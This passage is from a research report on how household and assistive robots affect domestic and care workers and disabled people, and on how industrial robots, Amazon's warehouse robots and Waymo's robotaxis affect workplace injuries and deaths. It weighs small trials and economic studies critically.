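Poor families are unlikely to be the first to buy robots. 1X's $499 monthly subscription would take about 17 percent of the gross pay of a full-time home care aide on the median wage. The British Academy's *If robots steal our jobs, will they also take out our trash?* notes that poorer people already spend more time on housework than richer people, and that expensive cleaning robots could widen the difference. Greenwood and colleagues found that poorer families bought appliances later, after prices had dropped, so the inequality might be temporary, though a delay of ten or twenty years would still last for a large part of a person's working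 life.

The early buyers are also the people who employ cleaners, so paid workers could lose work before most of the gains reach people who do unpaid housework. Cleaners would probably lose hours before they lose jobs. For example, a cleaner might have ten clients who each want three hours a week. If three of them buy robots and ask her to come every other week, she loses 4.5 of her 30 hours, or 15 percent of her income, without being dismissed. If she works informally, the change may not appear in official statistics.

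Domestic workers in rich countries are more exposed to replacement by robots than those in poorer countries, especially if they only clean. Robots can't compete on price where a domestic worker earns a few dollars an hour, and more than four fifths of domestic workers live in developing and emerging countries. A live-in worker who also cooks and minds the children is harder to replace, just as general servants were harder to replace than laundresses in the 1930s. But she would lose the most if she were replaced, because her home and perhaps her visa depend on the job. If rich countries need fewer of these workers, women who would have migrated lose one of the few legal routes open to them.

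Servants displaced in the 1940s could move into factories and offices, but a migrant domestic worker whose visa doesn't allow her to change employers can't take another job, however many vacancies there are. The harm robots do to domestic workers therefore depends partly on immigration and labour law.

Domestic workers' organisations make a similar point about technology in general. In a statement for International Women's Day, IDWF (2023) wrote that technology can empower domestic workers "only insofar as standard and traditional labor protections already exist for them". It called labour rights "a Prerequisite, not a Result" of technological progress and demanded that domestic workers' voices be "central to its development and to its ownership". That statement was about using technology to organise workers, and in its 2025 statement IDWF warned about digital platforms that make work more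 precarious. Neither passage is about robots, but the principle would cover a machine trained on video of a cleaner at work.

Bridgespan's *How Communities Led the National Domestic Workers Alliance's Use of AI* (2026) describes how the US National Domestic Workers Alliance approached AI cautiously and wanted clear guardrails, but also looked for opportunities. The Alliance's members and staff tried out new care technologies on a tour in San Francisco.

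IDWF argued in a 2025 statement on care that growing care needs "will continue to rely on domestic workers". The federation has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the AI experts' low ratings for childcare and adult care also support it. The ratings are less reassuring for women who only clean.

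## What do assistive robots do for people with disabilities?

Assistive robots let some people with severe paralysis eat, drink, scratch an itch or fetch something from another room without asking for help. Most tests outside laboratories involve only a few users, and it is unclear whether the robots reduce the hours that paid attendants work. The evidence on how robots affect disabled people's own jobs is better, but it concerns industrial robots.

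### Feeding robots

The simplest feeding robots sit on a table and move a spoon along a fixed path. Users of the Obi press a switch to choose among four compartments of food. The robot can scoop but can't pick up separate pieces, according to *Kiri-Spoon* (2025), which tested a new kind of spoon on it with four residents at a time at a home for disabled adults in Virginia. Most commercial feeding robots of the past two decades are no longer sold.

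Research robots add cameras, so they can handle ordinary meals. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, describe a robotic arm with a fork that attaches to a wheelchair or a hospital table. Each bite works roughly like this:

1. The user taps a piece of food in a live picture on a phone or tablet, by touch, voice or mouth joystick.
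2. Software outlines the piece, and the user confirms the choice.
3. The arm skewers the food. A force sensor stops it if it pushes too hard.
4. A camera finds the user's face, and the arm stops near the mouth so that the user can take the bite.

Six people with motor impairments used a robot arm to eat a meal in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. They could pause it at any point and steer it directly. The robot succeeded in 65 to 88 percent of its attempts to pick up food, and users in an earlier study had considered 80 percent good enough. The median bite took between one and almost two and a half minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Researchers had to step in between one and ten times per meal. Usability grades ranged from F to A+, and the F came from a man who already had a way to feed himself.

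One of the six, Jonathan Ko, who is paralysed from the neck down, then ate ten meals with the robot at home over five days. In half of the meals, the robot picked up at least 80 percent of the bites by itself, and Ko sometimes steered the arm when it struggled. An occupational therapist judged that he went from fully dependent at meals to needing only supervision. He could eat while watching television but not while working, because he had to watch the robot and he types by dictation. In University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025), he mentions problems that would not show up in a laboratory, such as the robot being heavy enough to tilt the table.

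In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) let users change a feeding robot's behaviour by speech or text, which a language model turns into new instructions. They tested the robot at home with two people. Cost, complexity and limited adaptability still hold these robots back, according to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026).

### Robotic arms on wheelchairs

The best-known wheelchair-mounted arm is the JACO, made by the Canadian company Kinova. Users operate it with the same controls that they use to drive their wheelchair, such as a joystick, head switches or a "sip-and-puff" tube they breathe into. A joystick moves in only two dimensions, so the user switches between modes, such as one for moving the hand and another for turning the wrist.

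The JACO robotic arm is widely claimed to be able to cut caregiving time by 41 percent. The figure comes from a 2011 study by Maheu and colleagues, in which 31 people with upper-limb disabilities tried the arm in a controlled setting and then filled in a questionnaire. Most were guessing how much time they would save with an arm they had only just tried. Anthem's *Robotic Arm Assistive Devices* (2026), a US health insurer's coverage policy, notes that the figure relies on the participants' own estimates and that nobody observed their caregivers.

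Studies of long-term users suggest a much smaller effect. Beaudoin and colleagues (2019) studied seven people who had used JACO for at least six months, along with five of their family caregivers, and concluded that the arm might reduce the need for help only slightly. For *Social impact of the JACO wheelchair-mounted robotic arm*, Atigossou, Faieta and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 users and 11 family caregivers in Quebec. Some described needing less human help, some saw no change and some reported new problems. Most of these caregivers gave more than 30 hours of care a week, so they should have noticed a 41 percent cut.

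Spittel, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *User expectations and experiences of an assistive robotic arm*, surveyed 14 Germans with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that gradually paralyses the body. Ten used the JACO robotic arm every day, the other four several times a week, and all of them found it useful. However, 32 patients in the study had received an arm, and those who stopped using it were probably less likely to answer the survey.

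### Stretch at home

Stretch, made by the US company Hello Robot, is a wheeled base with a pole, a telescoping arm and a gripper. Unlike an arm on a wheelchair, it can fetch things from another room and help someone who is in bed. In *Independence in the Home*, Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues (2023) brought one to Henry Evans's home for a week. Evans, then 62, cannot speak and has quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) after a stroke. A sensor on a chin strap turned his head movements into robot movements, and he clicked a mouse button with his thumb to switch between driving, moving the arm and using the gripper.

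Evans completed all 17 planned tasks, 13 of them without a researcher having to reset anything. Every day he used the robot to move a blanket, wipe his face with a tissue and throw the tissue away. The whole routine took about 16 and a half minutes on the first day and just under nine on the last. Scratching an itch still took more than five minutes at the end of the week.

Lining up the gripper with a distant object was especially hard, so the researchers added a form of shared control:

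$$u = u_h + \alpha\, u_a$$

Here *u<sub>h</sub>* is the user's command, *u<sub>a</sub>* is the correction that would line the gripper up with the object, and *α* is the software's confidence about which object the user wants. The software scores each object 1/(1 + 5*d*), where *d* is the object's distance from the gripper, and sets *α* to the difference between the two highest scores.

Suppose *d* is in metres and the gripper is 0.1 from one cup and 0.5 from another. The scores are 0.67 and 0.29, so *α* is 0.38 and the robot helps noticeably. If the second cup is 0.12 away, its score is 0.63 and *α* falls to 0.04, so Evans is almost entirely in control. With this help, he fetched a can from about ten feet away 70 percent faster. Clearing two cups took him as long as it had without help, but he no longer knocked one over.

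Some people can't use head movements either. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulator* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), a 39-year-old man with complete quadriplegia controlled Stretch with the muscles of his paralysed forearms. Fabric sleeves with 128 electrodes each picked up the weak electrical signals his muscles produced when he tried to turn a wrist. A neural network trained on his signals predicted the intended gesture many times a second, and the robot moved only when at least six of the last eleven predictions agreed.

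He used the robot at home for 12 days and completed 11 different tasks, including drinking from a cup, wiping surfaces and photographing his aquarium. Each took between 2 and 13 minutes. He had never controlled such a robot before, so the result is more informative than another test with Evans, who has taken part in robotics studies for years. But a researcher stayed nearby to stop the robot if necessary, and the team typically had to retrain the software twice a day.

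### Exoskeletons and companion robots

Exoskeletons and companion robots have been tested in larger trials, with more modest results. A leg exoskeleton is a motorised frame that lets someone with paralysed legs stand and walk. In a randomised trial by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, published in 2024, 161 veterans with spinal cord injuries used either a wheelchair alone or a wheelchair and an exoskeleton at home for four months. Those with the exoskeleton were no more likely to report a meaningful improvement in quality of life.

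Walking may also matter less to users than engineers assume. *Stakeholders and Contextual Factors in the Implementation of Assistive Robotic Arms* notes that people paralysed in all four limbs often rank arm and hand function above walking. But many of the veterans in the trial had working arms, so this preference probably doesn't explain the result.

PARO, the robotic seal that the Sakura care home tried, responds to touch. *A Survey of Robotic Systems for Nursing Care* explains that it is meant to bring the benefits of animal therapy to places that can't have animals. The largest trial, by Moyle and colleagues in 2017, covered 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some homes used PARO, some used the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and some continued their usual care.

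Residents with the working robotic seal looked at and talked to it more than residents with the switched-off one. On video, they also showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents under usual care, but a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference between the groups. Both seals reduced the time residents spent showing no emotion, so part of the benefit came from having a soft toy and some attention. An economic analysis of the trial found that the switched-off seal was slightly better value for money.

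### Prices, insurance and abandonment

The prices below come from Nanavati and colleagues, except for the last two rows, which are approximate US prices.

| Robot | Price |
| --- | --- |
| Neater Eater, table-mounted feeder | $6,500 |
| Obi, table-mounted feeder | $8,625 |
| Wheeled robot that the user steers to eat | $17,950 |
| Research feeding robots based on a wheelchair arm | $50,000 |
| PARO | $6,000 |
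| Leg exoskeleton (Medicare's payment) | $91,000 |

Costs have fallen a lot since the first experiments. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes an earlier robot that fed Evans yogurt at home. Eight other people tried it in a laboratory. Nanavati and colleagues put its price at $400,000.

In the United States, a person's insurer largely determines whether they can get a robotic arm. Anthem considers wheelchair arms and feeding robots "investigational" for every diagnosis, and Molina Healthcare's *Wheelchair Mounted Robotic Arm Devices* also calls the arms experimental and unproven. Medicare, the federal programme for older and some disabled people, has no policy on the arms. California's Medicaid programme for people on low incomes has covered them since September 2024, according to Disability Rights California's *How To Get Medi-Cal To Cover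 An Assistive Robotic Arm*. Applicants have to qualify for a power wheelchair, show that cheaper equipment would not meet their needs, and be expected to use the arm daily.

The insurers are right that the studies are small and mostly lack comparison groups, but refusing to pay also keeps the studies small. *JACO Assistive Robotic Device* reports sales of just over 200 units in more than 25 countries, several years after the arm's launch in 2010. A trial as large as the one for PARO would have needed twice as many users as the arm had.

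People with a progressive disease may die or become too ill to use a robotic arm while they wait for a decision. Of the 85 German ALS patients for whom doctors recommended an arm, only 32 received one, after an average wait of about 230 days. Insurers turned down 15 patients, and another 11 died before they could get an arm. The arm was unsuitable for 16 more, in some cases because the disease had progressed, and 11 changed their minds.

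Little is known about how many people stop using their robots. For assistive devices in general, researchers often cite a 1993 survey by Phillips and Zhao, which found that 227 disabled American adults had abandoned 29 percent of their devices. People might abandon robots more often, because robots take longer to set up than a grab rail or a cane. Ko's caregivers said they would feed him by hand when he was in a hurry. He thought that was reasonable and didn't expect to use the robot for every meal.

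### Do these robots replace attendants?

Suppose an attendant works 30 hours a week for a JACO user at the median aide's wage of $16.78 an hour. If the arm saved 41 percent of that time, it would save about $10,700 a year in wages, and a $50,000 robot would pay for itself in a little under five years. If it saved 10 percent, this would take 19 years, not counting repairs. Both periods would be shorter for a user who hires through an agency, because agencies charge more than they pay their aides.

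Even the smaller saving may not happen, because attendants' time is hard to divide up. None of the robots in these trials bathed or dressed anyone or lifted them out of bed, so somebody still has to come every morning and evening. Feeding robots also create work, because a caregiver has to prepare the food, set up the Obi, watch the meal and clean the machine. While Ko ate with his robot, one of his caregivers did the laundry, and at another meal a caregiver ate with him. The robot changed how the caregivers spent the hour, but Ko still needed somebody there.

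There is unmet need for care. KFF, a US health policy organisation, counted about 710,000 people on waiting lists for Medicaid home care in 2024. In England, Skills for Care estimated that adult social care had about 111,000 vacancies in 2024/25, or 7 percent of all posts. Robots could fill some of these gaps, as in Japan's nursing homes.

But these figures overstate how much robots could help. About three quarters of the people on the US lists have intellectual or developmental disabilities, and many of them need supervision and company more than they need a mechanical arm. Many states also add people to a list without checking whether they are eligible.

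Assistive robots probably fill unmet needs best between caregiver visits. No agency will send someone for two minutes at 3 a.m. to adjust a blanket. In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, some participants said they would try the robotic arm first when they were alone or a caregiver was hard to get, but might prefer a caregiver for an urgent task. Robots used this way displace almost no paid work.

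### What disabled people say about them

Many users value control more than speed. Five of the six people in the first feeding trial agreed that they felt safe with the robot, and the group rated it above their caregivers for control and independence. Tyler Schrenk, a quadriplegic man who helped design the robot and died before the home trial, had for a long time let only his mother feed him. He said that with a robot, "it would be me feeding me".

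Assistive robots can also spare people from having to ask for help. Ko imagined leaving a plate beside him all day and taking a bite every half hour, without guilt, because nobody would be waiting for him. Someone who can't move has to ask for help even with an itch. When asked which tasks he would rather give to the robot than to a caregiver, Evans answered, "Definitely scratching itches."

Users disagree about which tasks suit a robot. The power wheelchair users generally didn't want one for personal care or close physical contact, whereas Evans wanted one to wipe his mouth and feed him soft food. This may be partly because he had spent a week using a robot near his face.

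Robots can also give people more privacy, since an attendant has to be in the room to feed or wash them. The user steers Stretch, so no remote operator has to see into the home, unlike with the household humanoids described earlier. But Stretch has cameras, and a commercial version might send its video to the manufacturer.

The main fear is that funders will use robots as a reason to withdraw attendants. In the independent living movement, which disabled activists founded in the 1960s and 1970s, independence means deciding who helps you and when, not managing without help. A person who can drink without help using a robotic arm may still want an attendant for other things, but an official assessing their needs might see the arm as a reason to cut the attendant's hours.

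At least one council has already used a much simpler product than a robot in place of a carer. Elaine McDonald needed help to reach a commode at night. Her London council decided to give her incontinence pads instead of a night carer, although she was not incontinent, and expected to save about £22,000 a year. In 2011, the UK Supreme Court ruled in the council's favour.

This puts people who want a robotic arm in a difficult position. Arguing that the arm will reduce their need for care can help persuade an insurer, and Anthem cites the lack of such evidence as a reason not to pay. But if that argument succeeds, it also gives the funder a reason to cut their attendant's hours. If an official applied the 41 percent estimate, which is based on guesses 31 people made in 2011, to someone with 30 hours of care a week, that person would lose about 12 hours.

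### Does robot care isolate people?

In a 2006 article about older people, the philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow made the best-known case against robot care. They argued that robots can't provide real concern or affection, that institutions under pressure to save money would use them to replace people, and that many residents would lose most of the human contact they had left. They also objected to robot pets, because the comfort they give depends on believing the pet has feelings. In 2012, Amanda and Noel Sharkey raised similar concerns about isolation and deception, and added the loss of privacy and of control over one's own life. They accepted that robots could help older people if their use followed careful guidelines.

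A common reply to this objection is that the alternative to a robot is often no help at all, rather than good human care. Someone who waits alone for hours until the next visit loses no company when a robot fetches a drink. The reply is strong for gaps between visits but weak when a care home buys robots so it can employ fewer staff.

In 2010, Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson argued that robots could improve relationships by taking over chores, so that relatives visit because they want to, not because somebody has to do the lifting. Ko's dinner with his caregiver fits this view, as does the earlier finding that care workers in Japanese nursing homes with robots spent more effort on human contact. But the Sparrows could reply that a funder will usually prefer to turn the freed time into savings.

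The concern about deception applies mainly to PARO and people with dementia, because people don't think a robotic feeding arm loves them. Even with PARO, it's hard to say how much deception there is, since people also enjoy dolls and films without believing they are real.

The home trials can't show how robots affect isolation, because they lasted a week or two and brought many researchers into the home. Finding out would take a study that counts hours of human contact for a year or more after a robot arrives.

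### Disabled workers and industrial robots

Robots also affect disabled people as workers. *Automation and Disability* (Vu and Yin, 2026) applies the shift-share method from the factory studies to people with and without disabilities. It estimates that industrial robots reduced the employment rate between 1993 and 2014 by 3.4 percentage points for disabled people and 3.7 points for other people. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

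A similar percentage-point fall in employment is a bigger proportional loss for disabled people because far fewer of them had jobs to begin with. In 1990, 36 percent of working-age disabled people were employed, compared with 70 percent of others. The estimated losses amount to about 10 percent of disabled people's jobs and 5 percent of other people's.

The results also differ a lot between kinds of disability.

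| Kind of difficulty | Change in employment rate (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Seeing or hearing | −5.5 |
| Walking or climbing stairs | −2.3 |
| Going out alone, for example to a doctor | −1.8 |
| Concentrating, remembering or deciding | −0.9 (not significant) |
| Dressing or bathing | +0.6 (not significant) |

Vu and Yin suggest that people with impaired sight or hearing may find it harder to retrain or to move into service jobs. They did not test this explanation. They also find that a university degree protected disabled workers less than it protected others, perhaps because employers were less willing to hire them for the jobs that robots couldn't do.

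The comparison between groups is more reliable than the size of the losses. The estimates imply that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the employment rate of people without disabilities by about 2.4 points, six times Acemoglu and Restrepo's local estimate. Vu and Yin calculate that robots displaced about 213,000 disabled workers, but they multiply the fall in the employment rate by the number of disabled people in the workforce, when the fall is a share of all disabled people of working age. Correcting this would more than double the number, while using Acemoglu and Restrepo's smaller effect would reduce it.

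The car industry has about 96 percent of the weight in these estimates, even more than in Acemoglu and Restrepo's. Vu and Yin warn that service robots will spread to retail, healthcare and hospitality, which employ many disabled people. The sensory result may not hold in those industries, since a deaf hotel cleaner and a deaf car worker would face different robots and have different jobs to move to.

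### Working through a robot

Robots can also create jobs for people who can't leave home. At the Avatar Robot Café in Tokyo, which the Japanese company OryLab opened as a permanent site in 2021, staff with conditions such as ALS or spinal cord injuries greet customers, take orders and serve drinks through robots they operate remotely. Some control the robot with a mouse and others with their eyes.

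A 2020 study by Takeuchi, Yamazaki and Yoshifuji evaluated an earlier two-week version of the café with ten disabled workers. It found that the work was fulfilling and that the workload could be adapted to each person. Yoshifuji runs OryLab. A two-week trial also can't show whether such jobs last or pay a living wage.

The café's model probably suits only certain kinds of work. The man with the electrode sleeves needed two to 13 minutes for each household task, so few employers would pay him to wipe tables through a robot. Café customers pay partly for the conversation, and a worker who moves slowly can still be good company. The same is true of reception work, museum tours and some kinds of teaching.

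Companies that sell household robots also need remote operators, and better controls could let disabled people do those jobs. But Tau's operators work on site, and the company may not need them for long. Jobs in which customers want to meet the person operating the robot seem likely to last longer.

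## Do robots make dangerous work safer?

In the parts of the United States where industrial robots spread, factory workers had fewer injuries, but more residents died from drugs and alcohol. Amazon's warehouses with robots had fewer severe injuries but many more minor ones. Waymo's driverless cars have about a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers. There seems to be no comparable evidence for robots in private homes. Aides there are much more likely to hurt their backs at work than to die.

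### How dangerous the jobs are

In 2024, 5,070 people died from injuries at work in the United States, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026). The table's figures come from the bureau's *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations*.

| Occupation | Deaths in 2024 | Deaths per 100,000 full-time workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
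| Logging workers | 51 | 110.4 |
| Fishing and hunting workers | 24 | 88.8 |
| Roofers | 104 | 48.7 |
| Refuse and recycling collectors | 36 | 37.4 |
| Underground mining machine operators | 12 | 35.6 |
| Truck drivers and driver/sales workers | 950 | 25.7 |
| Construction labourers | 334 | 15.8 |
| Welders | 42 | 6.9 |
| Registered nurses | 13 | 0.4 |
| All workers | 5,070 | 3.3 |

A logger who worked for 30 years at the 2024 rate would have about a 3 percent chance of dying from an injury on the job. Truck driving is less deadly per worker but kills nearly 19 times as many people as logging. The rates for small occupations are rough; for example, three more deaths among underground mining machine operators would have raised their rate by a quarter.

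Several of these jobs are also among the most exposed to robots. Sartor and colleagues rank construction and extraction; farming, fishing and forestry; and transportation and material moving as the three most exposed job families. Workers in these families suffered 2,671 of the deaths in 2024, or 53 percent, although they make up only about one in seven workers. Anthropic also rates driving as highly exposed. A high exposure score doesn't mean that robots can do every task in a job, such as felling a tree on a steep slope.

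Cheaper equipment can also protect workers without replacing them. The television station WFTV reports that contact with objects or equipment killed 40 of the 51 loggers who died, and that falls, slips and trips killed 83 of the 104 roofers who died. An enclosed cab protects a logger from many falling branches, and a harness can stop a roofer's fall. A fair test of a roofing robot would therefore compare it with a roofer who wears a harness.

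Home care aides have the opposite pattern of risk, with very few deaths and many injuries. Healthcare support workers, a group that includes the 4.3 million aides, had 26 fatal injuries in 2024, so the rate for aides is at most about 0.6 deaths per 100,000 jobs. Aides' main physical risk is back injury from lifting and turning clients. Between 2005 and 2011, large US workplaces in hazardous industries reported 10.2 injuries a year per 100 workers in services, compared with 6.3 in manufacturing and 6.0 in construction. Of those service workplaces, 97 percent were in health care. They were mostly institutions, but each lift is unlikely to be less dangerous in a private home, where an aide often has no colleague or ceiling hoist to help.

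### Where robots already take the risk

Robots took over some very dangerous tasks decades ago, nearly always under remote control. The British Army began using the Wheelbarrow, a small tracked vehicle, for bomb disposal in Northern Ireland in 1972. A technician steers it up to a suspect car and tries to disable the bomb from a distance. Speed hardly matters and the technician keeps the job, so the robot makes the work much safer while displacing almost no one.

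Robots in nuclear decommissioning go where radiation is too strong for people. In November 2024, the operator of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant used a remote-controlled telescopic device to collect its first sample of melted fuel, which weighed less than a gram. An estimated 880 tonnes remain in the reactors. Radiation has disabled several robots there, and workers still had to enter the reactor building to set up the device.

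Mining robots displace people. The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks at its iron ore mines in Western Australia, supervised from a control centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. One controller can supervise many trucks, so automation removes most of the drivers' work as well as the danger.

Remote control can also create new dangers. In US coal mines, operators of continuous mining machines, which cut coal from the face of a tunnel, used to sit on the machine. Remote controls let them stand further from the unstable roof, but put them on foot next to a heavy machine in a narrow passage. The machines crushed or pinned more than 30 miners to death before regulators required sensors that stop the machine when someone comes too close. Household robots will work just as close to people, though with much less force.

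### Fewer injuries in factories

*Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) applied the shift-share design from the employment studies to injuries, using robot data from nine European countries as the instrument. The injury data came from reports that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a federal regulator, collected from about 80,000 workplaces a year from 2005 to 2011. The table shows the effect of one standard deviation more robots, or 1.34 per thousand workers.

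| Injuries per 100 full-time workers | Average | Effect of robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All recorded injuries | 7.13 | −1.17 |
| Led to days off, lighter duties or a transfer | 4.19 | −0.84 |
| Led to days off | 2.15 | +0.13 (not significant) |

Total injuries fell by 16 percent. The effect came from manufacturing, where injuries fell by 28 percent, and Gihleb and colleagues found no significant change in construction, transport, retail or services. They also found that the places that later got more robots weren't already becoming safer between 1996 and 2001.

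Injuries serious enough to keep somebody off work did not fall. Subtracting the rows shows that most of the decline was in cases where the injured worker went on lighter duties or moved to another job. Gihleb and colleagues note that employers may report days off unreliably, so robots may have prevented some serious injuries without the reduction appearing in the data.

The fall in the injury rate also doesn't prove that any job became safer. Suppose a factory has 20 welders, who have 15 injuries per 100 workers a year, and 80 other employees, who have 5. The factory's overall rate is 7. If robots replace ten of the welders and nothing else changes, the rate falls to 6.1, because a smaller share of the workers now do the most dangerous job.

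Gihleb and colleagues partly avoid this problem in a second analysis, which follows 6,228 German workers from 1994 to 2016. They assigned each person the robot adoption of their starting industry, so moving to a safer industry later didn't affect the measure. An increase of one standard deviation in robot adoption made people 5 percent less likely to report a disability and 4 percent less likely to do very physical work. Only 6.4 percent of the sample reported a disability, so the 5 percent drop equals 0.3 percentage points.

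The US study estimates that the actual growth in robots between 2005 and 2011 saved about $1.7 billion a year in injury costs. The calculation has two mistakes that offset each other. It applies the average effect to all 153.5 million people who worked in 2011, though the effect appeared only in manufacturing. It then divides the result by seven years, although the injury rate is already annual. Using the manufacturing effect and about 11.7 million factory workers gives roughly 57,000 fewer injuries a year by 2011, worth $1.3 billion at the study's estimate of $23,000 per injury. For comparison, all US work injuries cost $171 billion in 2019.

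Industrial robots appear to have improved safety in China too. Workplaces in Chinese cities became safer as robots spread, according to a 2025 study by Luo and colleagues described on VoxDev, a website where economists summarise their research.

### Faster work at Amazon

Warehouse robots seem to have changed which injuries people get. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2024) found in *Lucy and the chocolate factory* that robots were associated with 40 percent fewer severe injuries and 77 percent more non-severe ones. Severe injuries include broken bones and traumatic falls (George Mason University, *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*, 2025). The data cover more than 140 Amazon warehouses in the United States from 2016 to 2020 (Such Science, *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*).

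Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the increase in minor injuries to a faster pace. In an older warehouse, a picker walks between shelves to collect items. Robert Morua, an Amazon manager, told the technology news site GeekWire that he used to walk 20 miles a night. In a warehouse with robots, the picker stands in one place while robots bring the goods. Pickers who walk less probably have fewer falls and collisions. But walking also rests their arms and shoulders between items, and without it they can pick many more items an hour.

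Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picker's rate rises from 100 items an hour to 300. A better-designed workstation might halve the risk of strain from each item, but the picker would still get 1.5 times as many strain injuries. The risk per item would have to fall by two thirds to keep the number of injuries constant.

A 40 percent fall in severe injuries and a 77 percent rise in minor ones reduce the total only if severe injuries used to outnumber minor ones by more than about 1.9 to 1. If the two were equally common, the total rises by about 18 percent, and workers are better off only if a severe injury is at least 1.9 times as bad as a minor one. A broken hip is surely that much worse than a shoulder strain, though a strain classed as minor can become chronic.

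Other comparisons of Amazon warehouses conflict. *Amazon’s ‘Safe’ New Robot Won’t Fix Its Worker Injury Problem*, by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, cites company records obtained by the news organisation Reveal. In those records, serious injuries were more common in warehouses with robots than in those without between 2016 and 2019. Amazon reports that in 2022 its warehouses with robots had lower rates of both recorded injuries and injuries that led to lost working time. Definitions probably explain some of the conflict, because a repetitive strain that keeps somebody on light duty for a month may count as serious in one analysis and minor in another. The comparisons also cover different years, and both sides have an interest in the answer. Simple comparisons like these are weak evidence because Amazon may put robots in its newest and busiest buildings.

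Managers set the pace of work, so the same robots could do less harm with lower targets. OSHA's investigations at Amazon found a high risk of strain injuries from fast work, long hours, heavy items and awkward movements. Most of these hazards don't depend on robots.

Household robots could increase injuries in home care in a similar way. An aide who visits six clients a day and lifts each of them twice does 12 lifts. If robots took over the laundry and cleaning, and the agency shortened visits so that the aide could see nine clients, the aide would do 18 lifts, and lifting is the part of the job that injures backs. A lifting robot might prevent this, but the staff at the Sakura care home rejected theirs, and none of the household humanoids on sale lifts people.

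### Robotaxi crashes

Driving is the most common way to die at work, and 1,018 motor vehicle operators died on the job in the United States in 2024. Robotaxis remove this risk by removing the driver, and they also seem to crash less than human drivers. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and it compares their crashes with those of average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities.

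| Kind of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% | 56 |

Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the distance Waymo's cars drove, and Waymo's cars had about three. The reduction was 96 percent for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48 percent for rear-end collisions. The comparison does not account for who was at fault.

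Waymo's comparison data have several limits:

- The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the results reveal little about long-distance trucks.
- The human data come from police reports, which miss many crashes. Waymo adjusts for this in the figure for all injuries but not in the one for serious injuries, where the adjustment would probably make its cars look even better.
- The comparison leaves out crashes in which a Waymo car played a part without touching anyone, because police data don't count such vehicles either.
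- Average drivers include drunk people and teenagers. Professional drivers are probably safer, so replacing them would prevent fewer crashes.

Waymo's cars also haven't driven far enough for a reliable comparison on deaths alone. Americans die in crashes at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have about three fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has covered. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. None of these limits seems large enough to explain a gap of 82 percent.

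### Drugs, alcohol and early deaths

Gihleb and colleagues also found worse mental health in the same US areas and years in which they found fewer injuries. A one-standard-deviation increase in robots raised deaths from drug and alcohol abuse by 10.5 percent and the number of days a month people felt mentally unwell by 15 percent. The actual growth in robots from 2005 to 2011 was smaller and implies increases of about 3 and 4 percent. They found no significant effect on suicide, but had suicide data for only 542 counties.

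O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022), in *Death by Robots?*, used a similar approach for an earlier period, 1993 to 2007, when robots spread quickly through car factories. They found that one more robot per thousand workers led to about eight more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and about four more per 100,000 women of the same age. They attribute about 12 percent of the growth in overdose deaths among working-age adults to robots. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, lists drug overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease among the causes of the additional deaths.

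Eight deaths per 100,000 is a small part of the death rate at that age, which was roughly 500 per 100,000 for American men. But it is more than twice the rate of fatal work injuries for all workers, 3.3 per 100,000. Even if robots in an ordinary factory prevented every death at work, they would not make up for those eight deaths.

Opioids are the weak point in both studies. Doctors prescribed a lot of painkillers in car towns in the Midwest and nearby states, and painkiller addiction drove much of the rise in overdoses. If the drug companies' sales and the robots reached the same towns for unrelated reasons, the estimates of harm from robots include some harm that painkillers caused. The two causes can also reinforce each other, since a laid-off worker with a bad back and a prescription is at greater risk than one without. According to the IET, a professional body for engineers, O'Brien and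 colleagues concluded that a smaller supply of prescription opioids, a stronger safety net and higher minimum wages could limit the damage.

The studies also can't show whether the people who died had lost their jobs, because they count deaths among everyone in an area. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), by Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter, followed individuals by matching the earnings records of Pennsylvania workers in the 1970s and 1980s with death records up to 2006. Among men who had worked for the same employer for years, losing a job in a mass layoff raised the death rate by 50 to 100 percent in the following year. Twenty years later, it was still 10 to 15 percent higher. If that increase continued, a man laid off at 40 would lose one to one and a half years of life.

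Sullivan and von Wachter found that less healthy workers were not simply the first to lose their jobs, and that men who lost more income had larger increases in mortality. The workers they studied lost their jobs mostly because of recession and the decline of heavy industry, not robots. The health effects of losing a job probably don't depend much on why it disappeared, but they may be milder for people who soon find similar work, which many in Pennsylvania could not do in the early 1980s.

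Most people left without work by industrial robots stopped looking for a job, and evidence on Chinese imports suggests that some of them went on disability insurance. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that disability payments rose sharply in the US areas that faced the most import competition, along with early retirement and other benefits.

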